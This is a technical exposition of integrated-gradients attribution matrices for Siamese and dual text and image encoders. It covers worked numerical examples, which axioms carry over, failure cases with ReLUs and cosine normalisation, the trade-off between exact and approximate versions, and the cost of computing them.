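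### A worked matrix

Take a Siamese model with the encoder

e(x) = (x₁², x₁x₂)

and reference inputs of zeros. Let a = (1, 2) and b = (2, 1). The embeddings are e(a) = (1, 2) and e(b) = (4, 2), so the score is 1 × 4 + 2 × 2 = 8. The reference embedding is (0, 0), so the entries should add up to the full score.

The Jacobian of the encoder is

[[2x₁, 0], [x₂, x₁]].

The first row contains the derivatives of x₁², and the second contains those of x₁x₂. On the line to a, the point is (α, 2α) and the Jacobian is [[2α, 0], [2α, α]]. On the line to b, the point is (2β, β) and the Jacobian is [[4β, 0], [β, 2β]]. The averages of α and β are ½, so

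J_a = [[1, 0], [1, ½]] and J_b = [[2, 0], [½, 1]].

Multiplying each column by the distance its feature has moved gives the shares of the embeddings:

| Feature | Column of the integrated Jacobian | Distance | Share of the embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | (1, 1) | 1 | (1, 1) |
| a₂ | (0, ½) | 2 | (0, 1) |
| b₁ | (2, ½) | 2 | (4, 1) |
| b₂ | (0, 1) | 1 | (0, 1) |

The shares of a₁ and a₂ add up to (1, 2), which is e(a), and those of b₁ and b₂ add up to (4, 2), which is e(b). Each entry of the attribution matrix is the dot product of one share from a and one from b. For example, the entry for a₁ and b₁ is 1 × 4 + 1 × 1 = 5. The full matrix is

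A = [[5, 1], [1, 1]],

and its entries add up to 8.

Writing out the score as a polynomial explains these numbers. The model computes

f(x, y) = x₁²y₁² + x₁x₂y₁y₂,

and each term is worth 4 here. The first term contains only x₁ and y₁, so that pair receives all of it. In the second term, x₁ and x₂ share equally on one side and y₁ and y₂ share equally on the other, so each of the four pairs receives 1. This follows the monomial rule of the single-input method, applied to each input separately.

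The second term also shows why a positive entry does not always mean that the model compares two features directly. The pair of a₁ and b₂ receives 1, but the model never multiplies x₁ by y₂ alone. It compares the product x₁x₂ with y₁y₂, and the matrix distributes the result over all the pairs in the two products. In a text encoder, credit can spread in the same way when the meaning of a phrase depends on several words.

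### Row sums and ordinary integrated gradients

The rows of the worked matrix add up to 6 and 2, the same attributions that integrated gradients gave for the function 4x₁² + 2x₁x₂ at (1, 2). If we fix the second input at b = (2, 1), the Siamese model's score becomes that function, because e(b) = (4, 2).

The general rule is that the row sums of A are the ordinary integrated gradients attributions for

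φ(x) = f(x, b) − f(x, r_b).

To prove it, sum row i over j. The factors that involve b are

Σⱼ (J_b)ₖⱼ (b − r_b)ⱼ = hₖ(b) − hₖ(r_b),

by completeness for the embedding number hₖ. The row sum is therefore

Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ = (a − r_a)ᵢ Σₖ (J_a)ₖᵢ (hₖ(b) − hₖ(r_b)).

On the other side, φ(x) = Σₖ gₖ(x)(hₖ(b) − hₖ(r_b)). The differences hₖ(b) − hₖ(r_b) are constants, so the average derivative of φ with respect to xᵢ is Σₖ (J_a)ₖᵢ (hₖ(b) − hₖ(r_b)). Multiplying this by (a − r_a)ᵢ gives the same expression. By the same argument, the column sums are the attributions for f(a, y) − f(r_a, y). In the example, the columns also add up to 6 and 2.

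The matrix therefore adds detail to single-input attributions without contradicting them. Running integrated gradients on f(x, b) with b fixed gives the row sums of the matrix plus the attributions for f(x, r_b), which describe how a scores against a neutral text. If the score against r_b is always zero, those extra attributions are zero and the single-input attributions equal the row sums.

Joining the two inputs into one vector gives different attributions from the row and column sums. In the worked example, it divides the score of 8 between the two inputs, assigning 3 and 1 to the features of a, and 3 and 1 to the features of b. The row sums divide all 8 among the features of a, and the column sums divide the same 8 among the features of b, so adding the row and column sums together would count the score twice.

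### Which axioms carry over

The derivation shows that completeness holds for the mixed difference. So if only one feature in each input differs from its reference value, that pair of features receives all of M.

Linearity means that if a score is a weighted sum of two others, its matrix is the same weighted sum of their matrices. It holds because differentiating, averaging and multiplying by fixed distances all preserve weighted sums. We can therefore split the matrix from the worked example by embedding number. The first number, x₁², contributes [[4, 0], [0, 0]], and the second, x₁x₂, contributes [[1, 1], [1, 1]].

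The dummy axiom also holds. If the score never depends on feature i of the first input, the mixed derivatives for that feature are zero, and so is its entire row. A feature that does affect the score can also have a zero row if it doesn't interact with the other input. As with integrated gradients for one input, a feature that equals its reference value gets zero attribution even if the score depends on it.

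For a purely additive model, f(x, y) = u(x) + v(y), the attribution matrix is all zeros, however large the score is. A dual encoder can compute such a score if one encoder outputs (u(x), 1) and the other outputs (1, v(y)), because their dot product is u(x) + v(y). The shares of the first embedding have the form (c, 0) and those of the second have the form (0, d), so every dot product between them is zero. This model is a counterexample to the claim by Moeller and colleagues that dual encoders depend on interactions and not on individual features.

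Implementation invariance holds because the double integral depends only on the score function f and the inputs. Two dual encoders that give the same score to every pair of inputs get the same matrix, even if their embeddings differ. For example, if we double the first number in every embedding from one encoder and halve it in every embedding from the other, all the dot products stay the same. The first row of J_a doubles and the first row of J_b halves, so J_aᵀJ_b does not change either. This is useful because training does not meaningfully fix the scale or orientation of the embedding space.

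Swapping the inputs of a Siamese model transposes the matrix, so each pair of words keeps its credit. For example, let e(x) = x₁ + x₂, with a = (1, 2), b = (3, 1) and references of zero. The matrix for (a, b) is [[3, 1], [6, 2]], and the matrix for (b, a) is [[3, 6], [1, 2]]. The matrix need not be symmetric, since the first word of one text and the second word of the other are a different pair from the second word of the one and the first word of the other.

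### Where the double integral fails

Möller and colleagues describe their starting formula as "entirely general to any model with two inputs". The mixed difference is general, since it requires only four scores. Its equality with the double integral is not, as a model with a single ReLU shows:

f(x, y) = ReLU(x + y − 1).

With actual values of 1 and reference values of 0, f(1, 1) = 1 and the other three scores are 0. The mixed difference is 1, and the whole score depends on having both inputs present. But the function is flat on one side of the line x + y = 1 and a plane with constant slopes on the other, so its mixed second derivative is 0 on both sides. On the line, the derivative does not exist. The double integral therefore gives 0 instead of 1, so it misses the interaction.

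If x is fixed at 0.6 and y rises from 0 to 1, the slope of f with respect to x jumps from 0 to 1 when y reaches 0.4. The interaction between x and y occurs entirely at this jump. Integrating the derivative of the slope with respect to y misses the interaction, because that derivative is 0 everywhere except at the jump. Single-input integrated gradients does not have this problem, because it integrates the slope itself.

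Janizek and colleagues identified the same weakness in earlier methods based on second derivatives, which detect no interactions in ReLU networks. They replace each ReLU with softplus after training. For the example above, a softplus with a sharpness setting of 10 gives a double integral of about 0.86, and a setting of 100 gives about 0.99. These values are close to the correct value of 1, but they apply to a slightly different model.

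Dual encoders avoid the problem, even when they are full of ReLUs, because the formula for A averages first derivatives and contains no second derivatives. For example, let g(x) = ReLU(x − ½) and h(y) = ReLU(y − ½). At (1, 1) the score is ¼. Each encoder's slope is 0 for half of its line and 1 for the other half, so both integrated Jacobians are ½ and the attribution is ½ × ½ = ¼. The single-input condition still applies to each encoder, so the line may cross a kink but must not run along one.

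No dual encoder with embeddings of finite length can compute ReLU(x + y − 1) exactly. For each fixed y between 0 and 1, the score as a function of x has a kink at 1 − y. A dual encoder with embeddings of length K must form all of these functions as weighted sums of the same K functions of x. This is impossible because there are infinitely many of them and none is a weighted sum of the others. The counterexample therefore concerns models that process both inputs together.

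If such a joint model is smooth, the double integral is still valid and its terms still give a matrix for pairs. However, computing it requires second derivatives at many combinations of α and β, and integrated Jacobians are no longer available. Moeller and colleagues limit their later derivation to differentiable dual encoders, which states more accurately where the method applies.

### Whether an exact sum makes the attributions faithful

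An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes how the model arrived at its output. The 2023 paper argues that the entries are "provably correct" and faithfully show which aspects of the inputs are important to the model's output, because they add up exactly to the score. But many different matrices have the same sum, so an exact sum is not enough to show that the entries are faithful.

In the worked example, we can replace the straight path from the reference input to the actual input with one where one feature reaches its final value before the other starts to change. As in the single-input case, the credit for the product x₁x₂ then goes entirely to the feature that changes last. The table shows four choices of path for the same model and inputs.

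| Path for a | Path for b | Attribution matrix | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Straight line | [[5, 1], [1, 1]] | 8 |
| First feature moves first | Straight line | [[4, 0], [2, 2]] | 8 |
| Second feature moves first | Straight line | [[6, 2], [0, 0]] | 8 |
| First feature moves first | First feature moves first | [[4, 0], [0, 4]] | 8 |

All four matrices sum to 8, but their rows for a₂ sum to 2, 4, 0 and 4 respectively. Completeness therefore does not determine how important a₂ is. The last matrix comes from a method that also satisfies linearity, dummy, implementation invariance and transposition, so those axioms do not determine it either.

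Fixing all the row and column sums would still not determine the matrix. In a 2 by 2 matrix, adding t to two diagonally opposite entries and subtracting t from the other two leaves every row and column sum unchanged. The matrices for f₁ and f₂ at the start differ in this way. Their rows and columns all sum to 1, but they describe opposite pairings.

Any argument for the straight line has to come from the single-input theory. Each entry of A is built from integrated gradients attributions for the embedding numbers, and among monotone single-path methods only the straight line satisfies both symmetry preservation and affine scale invariance. Anyone who finds those requirements convincing for a single output can apply them to every number in both embeddings. The justification for the matrix then has the same strengths and weaknesses as the single-input argument. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn show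 that their result about monomials and Taylor series also covers interactions, so the way a method divides products such as x₁x₂y₁y₂ matters here too, since two methods can divide that product differently even when they agree on every total.

Möller and colleagues use the difference between the sum of the entries and the score to measure the error from replacing the integrals with finite sums. A large difference means that the calculation needs more steps. Opitz and colleagues recommend the exact version of the method to users who need a statement of how trustworthy an explanation is, but that statement covers only the accuracy of the calculation. All four matrices in the table have an error of zero.

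Other researchers define faithfulness by what happens when parts of the input are removed. Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, replace combinations of tokens and image patches with neutral values and measure the squared difference between the model's scores and those implied by the explanation. By this standard, an explanation that is exact for the complete inputs can be inaccurate when parts of them are removed. In the worked example, setting a₂ back to 0 lowers the score from 8 to 4, but deleting the second row of A implies a score of 6.

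The discrepancy can arise even when A is calculated correctly. The product x₁x₂ disappears when either factor is removed, so removing a₂ lowers the score by the full 4, and removing a₁ lowers it by all 8. These reductions add up to 12, more than the score itself. A complete method has to divide the product's value between its factors, so its attributions cannot also equal the effect of removing each feature alone.

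The developers of the method have since become more cautious. In the CLIP paper, Möller and colleagues write that their attributions "should not be regarded as guaranteed robust and faithful explanations". They cite the impossibility theorems of Bilodeau and colleagues and warn particularly against drawing conclusions about what would happen if a feature were different. The survey by Opitz and colleagues, which Möller co-wrote, states that no explanation method for similarity models is guaranteed to be faithful or gives the one true explanation. It recommends treating each method as a separate piece of evidence. For example, several kinds of study have independently suggested that text similarity models do not account sufficiently for negation.

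Users can also lose completeness by altering the matrix after calculating it. Shankar and colleagues use CLIP attributions to predict where people look in a picture while they listen to a sentence, so they need numbers that behave like probabilities. They set all negative entries to zero, on the grounds that negative attributions are generally considered unreliable, and rescale the rest to add up to 1. Suppose the entries are 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and −0.2, which add up to a score of 0.8. The largest entry is 0.75 of the score, but its value after rescaling is 0.6. The rescaled numbers can still predict gaze well, which is what the study needed, but they are no longer shares of the similarity score.

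## Exact and approximate versions for similarity models

### What a reference input must do in a dual encoder

The entries of the attribution matrix add up to the mixed difference,

f(a, b) − f(r_a, b) − f(a, r_b) + f(r_a, r_b).

Whatever remains of the last three terms ends up in the same entries as the score, and nothing in the matrix separates the two.

All three are zero for every pair of inputs only if each reference input scores zero against every possible partner, including the other reference. An input whose embedding is the zero vector would do this, but Möller and colleagues point out that such an input isn't easy to find. With cosine similarity, it can't exist, because cosine similarity scales all embeddings to length 1 before comparing them.

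Cosine similarity causes another problem in a Siamese model. If both texts have the same reference input, the two reference embeddings are identical and their cosine is 1, so one of the three unwanted terms has the maximum possible score.

For text, the reference input is again a row of padding tokens as long as the text. The exact version changes the model so that this padding scores zero. The approximate version leaves the model unchanged, so the extra terms remain.

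### Shifting the embeddings

In 2023, Möller and colleagues removed the three terms by subtracting the reference's embedding from every embedding:

e(c) = e′(c) − e′(r).

Here e′ is the original encoder and r is the padding row for the text c. The padding now has the zero vector as its embedding, so every score involving it is zero.

Suppose the original encoder gives (3, 1) and (2, 2) for two texts, and (1, 1) for the padding. The original dot product is 8. After the shift, which subtracts the padding embedding, the embeddings are (2, 0) and (1, 1), and their dot product is 2. This equals the mixed difference of the original model, 8 − 4 − 4 + 2.

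Subtracting a fixed vector does not change any derivative of the encoder, so the attribution matrix stays the same as long as the parameters do not change and the score is a dot product. Only the score changes, from 8 to 2, which matches the sum of the matrix's entries. The shift would make the sum exact for any reference input, even an ordinary sentence, so an exact sum is not evidence that the reference is neutral.

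The encoder's earlier training did not prepare it for the shifted score, which is a new similarity measure. Switching back to cosine would not undo the change, since the cosine in the example falls from 0.89 to 0.71. The researchers therefore fine-tuned the model (trained it a little further) on the STS benchmark, a collection of sentence pairs with human ratings of how similar the two sentences are in meaning. Five passes over its 5,749 training pairs, in groups of 16, take about 1,800 training steps.

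They also replaced cosine with the dot product, because cosine divides each vector by its length, which is undefined for the zero vector. However, the dot product has no upper limit, and a sentence compared with itself may not score 1.

### What the adjustment costs

The table shows how well the models' scores on the benchmark follow the human ratings. The figures are rank correlations multiplied by 100, so 100 would mean a model ranks all the pairs in the same order as people do. The two models whose names begin with "S-" had learned to compare sentences before the experiment, and the others had only general language training.

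| Starting model | Standard, cosine | Adjusted, cosine | Adjusted, dot product |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-MPNet | 87.6 | 85.9 | 82.6 |
| S-distillRoBERTa | 86.3 | 85.7 | 80.7 |
| MPNet | 86.3 | 85.1 | 80.4 |
| distillRoBERTa | 84.6 | 80.4 | 73.4 |
| RoBERTa | 86.1 | 77.7 | 68.8 |

The attributions explain the adjusted model's dot product. By that measure, the best adjusted model scores 82.6, which is 5 points below its standard counterpart at 87.6. Möller and colleagues call the loss modest, at 1.7 points, but they use the adjusted model's score when its embeddings are compared by cosine, which is 85.9. The loss also depends heavily on the starting model. RoBERTa, which had no earlier training on sentence comparison, loses more than 8 points even by cosine.

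### Restoring cosine similarity

Möller, Nikolaev and Padó (2024), in *Approximate Attributions for Off-the-Shelf Siamese Transformers*, kept the shift but trained the model with cosine similarity. They compared four versions of S-MPNet, again by the rank correlation of cosine scores with human ratings:

| Version | Embedding shift | Fine-tuning on the benchmark | Rank correlation × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
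| Unmodified | No | No | 83.4 |
| Tuned | No | Yes | 87.8 |
| Exact | Yes | Yes, with cosine | 87.5 |
| 2023 version | Yes | Yes, with dot product | 86.0 |

The tuned and exact models are the fair comparison because they had the same training and differ only in the shift. The exact model scores 0.3 points lower, and the difference is not statistically significant. The exact model scores about 4 points higher than the unmodified model, but this gain comes from training on this benchmark and is not evidence that the shift helps.

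Both papers measure performance only on the STS benchmark, which also supplied the training pairs. Neither shows whether a search engine could switch to a shifted encoder without returning worse results.

### Why skipping the zero vector is not enough

Cosine similarity brings back the problem of normalising the zero vector, which would mean dividing by zero. Möller and colleagues argue that this never happens in practice, because the first of the N points in the numerical sum lies one Nth of the way from the reference to the actual input. The program therefore never normalises the embedding of the reference.

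This avoids an error message but does not guarantee the right total. Close to the reference, a normalised embedding keeps its length of 1 and approaches some unit vector instead of shrinking towards zero.

The simplest case is an encoder that outputs a single number, e(x) = x, with a reference of 0 and two inputs that both equal 1. Their cosine is 1. The normalised embedding x/|x| is 1 for every positive x, so its derivative is 0 at every point in the sum, and the attribution is 0 instead of 1. The whole score comes from a jump at the reference, which adding more points does not capture.

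With longer embeddings, the sum can recover part of the score. For example, if e(x) = (x₁, x₂²), comparing the input (1, 1) with itself again gives a cosine of 1. Along the line, the embedding is (α, α²). It points almost exactly in the direction (1, 0) for small α, and at the end of the line its normalised value is (0.71, 0.71). The derivatives account only for the change between these two unit vectors, so the entries add up to 0.59.

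The remedy is to keep normalisation out of the integral. One computes the attributions for the dot product of the shifted embeddings and then divides every entry by the lengths of the two final embeddings. The total is

e(a) · e(b) / (|e(a)| |e(b)|),

which is the cosine. In both examples, the entries then add up to 1. The 2024 paper does not specify which of the two calculations produced its results. A user can tell them apart by increasing the number of steps. With division at the end, the gap between the sum and the score shrinks towards zero, whereas with normalisation along the line it generally levels off at some other value.

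Dividing at the end has a cost of its own, because it treats the lengths of the embeddings as constants although they depend on the words. Consider the encoder (x₁, x₂) and the encoder from the earlier worked matrix, (x₁², x₁x₂). The second is the first multiplied by x₁. Whenever x₁ is positive, the two embeddings point the same way, so both models give the same cosine. Yet for (1, 1) compared with itself, the matrices are

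[[½, 0], [0, ½]] and [[⅝, ⅛], [⅛, ⅛]].

Both add up to 1, but implementation invariance does not hold for the cosine score. This may matter for trained models, since a training objective based on cosine does not directly favor any particular length for the encoder's output vectors. Part of the attribution can then depend on lengths that do not affect any score.

### Attributions for unmodified models

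Exact attributions explain the shifted and fine-tuned model, which may not be the one a company actually uses. For unmodified models, Möller and colleagues keep cosine similarity and the padding references but leave out the shift. Padding carries no information, so its similarity to most sentences should be close to 0. Two rows of padding resemble each other, so their similarity should be close to 1. It can fall slightly short of 1 when the texts, and therefore the rows, have different lengths. Putting these values into the mixed difference gives

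f(a, b) + 1 ≈ Σᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼ.

The paper works through two sentences about a dog chasing a cat, one of which calls the cat a kitten and uses the passive. The tuned model gives them a similarity of 0.703. Their similarities to the padding are 0.030 and 0.051, and the two rows of padding have a similarity of 0.987. The entries therefore add up to

0.703 − 0.030 − 0.051 + 0.987 = 1.609,

which is more than twice the score. In the exact model, the score for the same sentences is 0.696 and the other three terms are all zero.

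Regrouping the sum shows what the extra credit is for:

(0.703 − 0.051) + (0.987 − 0.030) = 0.652 + 0.957.

The first bracket is how much the similarity to the second sentence rises when the first sentence replaces its padding. The second bracket is how much the similarity to the second sentence's padding falls with the same replacement. The second bracket accounts for 59% of the total and does not involve the words of the second sentence, yet the matrix distributes it over pairs that contain those words.

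Rescaling the matrix to sum to 0.703 would not remove the unwanted part, because there is no reason to expect that part to follow the same pattern as the rest. Möller and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot predict how it is spread over the pairs or whether it changes their order.

They also measured the three terms on the benchmark's test sentences. Of the similarities between sentences and padding, 85.8% lay within 0.1 of zero. The similarity between the two rows of padding fell below 0.9 in 6.7% of cases. An error of 0.1 is small for a pair of sentences with a similarity of 0.8, but it is as large as the similarity itself for a pair at 0.1.

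An independent implementation, the retrivex package, can return the terms for each pair along with the matrix, so users don't have to rely on these averages. Its default setting warrants caution because it attributes the score to the encoder layer with index 0, at the bottom of the network, while the 2024 paper checked the approximation only from the seventh layer upwards.

Normalisation is less of a problem here than in the exact model, since the padding no longer has a zero embedding. Normalisation can count as the last step of the encoder, as in the original derivation, and the entries then add up to the mixed difference of the cosines. Dividing by the lengths of the texts' embeddings instead would change the formula. For example, if the padding embeddings were half as long as those of the texts, the padding's similarity to itself would contribute about ¼ to the sum instead of 1.

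Software descriptions sometimes omit the extra 1. In *Similar, but why?*, Opitz, Michail and colleagues (2026) present *XPLAINSIM*, a toolkit that applies the method to unmodified text encoders, and write that the matrix entries sum to approximately the similarity score. The package page repeats this next to an example that uses cosine similarity and the same S-MPNet encoder. By the 2024 formula, the sum for such a model should be close to the score plus 1. If the score is 0.8, an entry of 0.2 would therefore be about a ninth of the total, not a quarter.

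### Agreement with the exact attributions

An ideal test would compute exact and approximate attributions for the same model, but the shift that makes attributions exact also changes the score. Möller and colleagues therefore compared the exact model with the tuned one on all the test pairs. They attributed the scores to the vectors at hidden layers seven to eleven of the network's twelve layers, counting from the input.

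Agreement was highest in layers near the output and for pairs of similar sentences. In layer eleven, the rank correlation between the two models' matrices averaged 0.81 for pairs with a score above 0.75. For all pairs with a score above 0.5, it averaged 0.60 in layer ten and 0.40 in layer nine.

The correlation fell steadily as the score fell, and for very dissimilar sentences the two matrices did not agree. The similarity of padding to padding may explain this. According to the formula, it contributes nearly all of the approximate matrix's total of about 1.1 when two sentences score 0.1.

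Rank correlation may be too strict, because it gives every entry the same weight. The matrix for the dog and the cat has 195 entries, most of them small, and the order of the small ones may be mostly noise. The researchers therefore also compared lists of the ten largest entries in each matrix, using the Jaccard coefficient, which divides the number of entries on both lists by the number on at least one. Two lists of ten that share nine entries have a coefficient of 0.82, and two that share seven have 0.54. The average coefficient was 0.83 in layer eleven and 0.60 in layer eight. For the three largest entries, the averages were 0.88 and 0.75.

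So the approximate version usually finds the most prominent pairs, even in layers where it gets much of the ranking wrong. Möller and colleagues recommend it for a first look at an unmodified model, and an exact model whenever the attributions have to be reliable. They nevertheless chose layer nine as the standard layer for their experiments, because its attributions are informative and feasible to compute. For an unmodified model, that choice makes the attributions considerably less reliable. Layer eleven is more reliable, but by then each token's vector contains more information from its context, so the row and column labels are less meaningful.

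The comparison could make the approximation look worse than it is. The exact and tuned models were fine-tuned separately and ended up with different parameters, so they may really match some words differently. The 2023 paper shows sentence pairs for which different models give similar scores but different attributions. Training the tuned model twice from different random starting points and comparing the two sets of matrices would show how much disagreement is normal, but the 2024 paper has no such control.

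The two versions also differ in how large their entries are. In some matrices, the positive entries add up to more than the highest possible total, which is 1 for exact attributions and 2 for approximate ones, and negative entries bring the total back down. This happened much more often with approximate attributions for the unmodified model than with exact ones. The researchers could not tell whether the approximation causes it or whether the unmodified model actually weighs matches and mismatches that heavily.

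### The version for images and captions

For CLIP, Moeller and colleagues use a black image as the reference for the image encoder and a fixed-length sequence of padding tokens for the text encoder. The term f(r_a, r_b) compares a black image with padding, so there is no reason to expect it to be 1. They assume instead that all three terms are close to zero, which lets them apply the method to existing CLIP models without a shift or further training. But they report no measurements of the three terms, so the size of the error is unknown.

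CLIP's training objective depends only on the differences between the scores of true and mismatched pairs. Adding the same amount to every score would leave the objective unchanged, so an uninformative input does not have to score zero.

Suppose, for illustration, that every score contained a constant 0.15 and that the reference inputs scored exactly that. For an image and a caption with a score of 0.30, the entries would add up to

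0.30 − 0.15 − 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.15.

The matrix would omit half the score, so its entries would not be shares of 0.30. It could still be just as useful, because a constant does not affect how images rank against each other.

The assumption fails when Moeller and colleagues compare two images, or two captions, by passing both through the same encoder, which is one of the uses they propose. The two reference inputs are then identical, for instance two black images, so their cosine is exactly 1. If the other two terms are small, the entries add up to about the score plus 1, just as they do for an unmodified sentence encoder.

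## Computing the attribution matrix

### The algorithm

The attribution matrix depends on two integrated Jacobians, and software has to estimate each of them from a finite number of points. Möller and colleagues space N points equally along each line. For a pair of texts, the calculation runs as follows:

1. Choose the reference inputs r_a and r_b, such as rows of padding tokens, and run the encoder on a, b, r_a and r_b. The four embeddings give the four scores in the mixed difference.
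2. Compute the interpolated inputs r_a + (n/N)(a − r_a) for n = 1 to N.
3. Run the encoder forward on each interpolated input.
4. For each number in the resulting embedding, run a backward pass, which computes the derivatives of that number with respect to all the input features. Together, these derivatives form the Jacobian at that point.
5. Average the N Jacobians to get J_a. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for b and average again to get J_b.
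6. Compute J_aᵀJ_b and multiply each entry by the distances (a − r_a)ᵢ and (b − r_b)ⱼ.
7. Add up all the entries that belong to the same pair of tokens to get the token-by-token table.
8. Add up the whole table and compare the total with the mixed difference from step 1.

The last step needs the mixed difference and not the score, because the two differ by about 1 for an unmodified sentence encoder.

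### Integration error in the worked example

The Siamese encoder e(x) = (x₁², x₁x₂), with a = (1, 2), b = (2, 1) and references of zero, has a score of 8. Every entry of its Jacobian is proportional to α, the position on the line. The true average of α is ½, but the points 1/N, 2/N, …, 1 lie slightly too close to the actual input, and their average is ½(1 + 1/N). Each integrated Jacobian is therefore too large by a factor of 1 + 1/N, and the entries add up to

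8(1 + 1/N)².

| Points per line (N) | Sum of the entries |
|---|---|
| 1 | 32 |
| 2 | 18 |
| 10 | 9.68 |
| 50 | 8.32 |
| 500 | 8.03 |

With N = 1, the only point is the actual input, so the calculation is the two-input counterpart of gradient times input. Gradient times input doubled the total in the earlier single-input example. Here both Jacobians are twice as large as they should be, so the total is four times too large.

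The midpoint rule places each point in the middle of its interval, at (n − ½)/N. These points average exactly ½, and the Jacobian in this example changes at a constant rate along the line, so the entries add up to 8 for any N. The rule is only approximate for the encoder e(x) = x³, where comparing 1 with itself should give 1. Ten midpoints give 0.995, while ten points at the ends of the intervals give 1.33.

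For smooth functions, the endpoint error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N and the midpoint error in proportion to 1/N². *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* points out that the midpoint rule needs no more gradient computations than the endpoint rule. Moeller and colleagues use the endpoints n/N for CLIP, so switching to midpoints would change very little code.

Gauss–Legendre integration spaces the points unevenly and gives them different weights. *Hypothesis Generation and Semantic Attribution in Inverse Perturbation Modeling* (2026) reports errors below 0.00001 for a biological model using 32 or 64 points. That model is not a dual encoder, so the result does not show how many points a sentence encoder needs.

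### What the sum check can miss

For integrated gradients with one input, *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that the gap between the sum of the attributions and the change in output equals the numerical error in that sum. But errors in individual attributions can cancel when they are added.

If the encoder is e(x) = x₁² + 2x₂ − x₂² and both inputs are (1, 1), with references of zero, each embedding is the single number 2 and the score is 4. Along the line from the reference to the input, the slope for x₁ rises from 0 to 2 while the slope for x₂ falls from 2 to 0. Each feature's true share of the embedding is therefore 1, and the true matrix is [[1, 1], [1, 1]]. The endpoint rule gives shares of 1 + 1/N and 1 − 1/N. These add up to 2 for every N, so the check gives an error of zero even with N = 1, when the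 computed matrix is [[4, 0], [0, 0]].

A safer test is to double the number of points and see whether the entries change. *Hypothesis Generation and Semantic Attribution in Inverse Perturbation Modeling* compares 16 points with 32 and goes on to 64 or 128 if necessary. It stops when the sum of the absolute changes is at most about a thousandth of the sum of the absolute attributions.

*Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) measures both kinds of error for an image classifier. With 8 steps, the smallest number tested, the total was within 1% of the change in output. The researchers checked the individual contributions against a 512-step calculation. With the 64 steps they chose, the errors were at least 100 times smaller than a typical contribution.

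Some methods make the sum exact by design. *IG-Lens* (2026), which divides a language model's predicted probability among its layers, uses an estimator whose attributions add up to the correct total for any number of steps. The sum check therefore cannot measure accuracy, and only repeating the calculation with more steps can reveal an error.

### The cost of a full Jacobian

A backward pass starts from one number, so an embedding of 768 numbers needs 768 backward passes at every point on the line. With 50 points, this takes 38,400 passes for each text and 76,800 for the pair. If we hold b fixed and attribute the score to the words of a alone, 50 backward passes are enough, because the score is a single number. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) likewise puts the computation for ordinary integrated gradients at roughly the number of steps times the computation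 for one gradient.

The points don't depend on one another, so a graphics processor can handle many of them in one pass. Batching them this way shortens the running time but doesn't reduce the amount of arithmetic. With batches of B points, each text takes 768 × N/B backward passes. The published figures each leave out part of this count. Möller and colleagues give N/B, which omits the embedding size. In their survey, Opitz and colleagues give twice the embedding size for a pair of texts, which is correct only if all the points fit into one batch.

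Memory is the other constraint. If each token has a vector of 768 numbers, the Jacobian for a text of 12 tokens has about 7 million entries. For 512 tokens it has about 302 million and takes up 1.2 gigabytes at 32-bit precision. In their paper on XPLAINSIM, Opitz and colleagues consider the method too computationally demanding for long texts without adaptation.

The amount of computation also limits large studies. In 2024, Möller and colleagues wanted to analyse more than 400,000 question pairs with two models, but did not have time to process them all with both. They used 148,315 pairs, with 100 steps each. At 768 backward passes per step for each text, that is about 23 billion passes per model before batching.

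### Cheaper ways to get the token table

Step 4 computes far more detail than the token table uses. The table shows only each token's share of the embedding, which is the sum of the Jacobian columns for that token's features, each multiplied by that feature's distance. This sum, called a directional derivative or Jacobian–vector product, is the rate at which the whole embedding changes when one token's vector moves along the line and the others stay fixed.

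A directional derivative takes much less compute than a full Jacobian because it needs a constant number of passes through the network, while the full Jacobian needs as many passes as the model's vectors have entries. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) notes that software can compute a directional derivative in a single forward-mode pass, which carries the derivative along as it runs the network forward. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026) makes the same comparison but uses two backward passes. The fastest attention software does not support the second derivatives that this method needs.

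For a text of 12 tokens, forward mode takes 12 passes per point instead of 768, or 600 passes instead of 38,400 with 50 points. It gives the same result in the worked example. When only a₁ moves, the embedding changes at the rate (2α, 2α). The average of this rate is (1, 1), which is the share of a₁ found earlier.

Mapping one phrase of a caption onto an image takes even less computation. The first step is to compute the phrase's share of the caption embedding, a vector d. The map is then the ordinary integrated gradients attribution for the single number g(x) · d, where g is the image encoder and d stays fixed. With 50 points, this takes 50 forward-mode passes for the caption and 50 backward passes for the image. Repeating it for every caption token gives the whole table, so the number of passes depends on the length of the caption and not on the number of image patches. These counts follow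 from the formula and are not measured running times. The implementations that Möller and colleagues describe differentiate each embedding component separately.

Using fewer points also reduces computation. *Non-Uniform Interpolation in Integrated Gradients for Low-Latency Explainable-AI* (2023) reports that uneven spacing gives lower errors than equal spacing with the same number of points. But *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) found that its own uneven spacing made only a minor difference to ordinary integrated gradients.

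Varying the number of points from case to case may help more. *XU-RS* used 512 points for 123 of its reference inputs and 2,048 for the other five. This was 28% of the points needed to use 2,048 for every reference, but the researchers did not run the larger calculation to compare the accuracy. For sentence pairs, one could start with a few points and add more only where the table still changes.

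### Errors at different layers

In 2023, Möller and colleagues measured the gap between the sum of the entries and the score at different layers of two encoders that both have twelve layers:

| Model | Attributed vectors | Steps | Error (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-MPNet | Layer 9 | 50 | 0.005 ± 0.005 |
| S-MPNet | Layer 7 | 1,000 | 0.002 ± 0.003 |
| S-MPNet | Layers below 7 | 2,500 | Not yet converging |
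| RoBERTa | Input | 2,500 | 0.01 ± 0.01 |

The two models differ greatly even though they are equally deep. In a shallower model, S-distillRoBERTa, the errors for all layers became small after few steps. Large language models also need different numbers of steps. For single-input integrated gradients, *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) used 500 steps for Falcon, Llama and Mistral but 1,000 for Qwen, whose errors shrank more slowly. A step count that works for one encoder therefore may not work for another.

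The 2024 paper cites these results as evidence that fewer than 200 steps are accurate enough down to layer seven, although the 2023 text gives 1,000 steps for that layer. The 2024 paper may allow a larger error, but it does not specify one. Even an error of 0.01 is a tenth of a score of 0.1.

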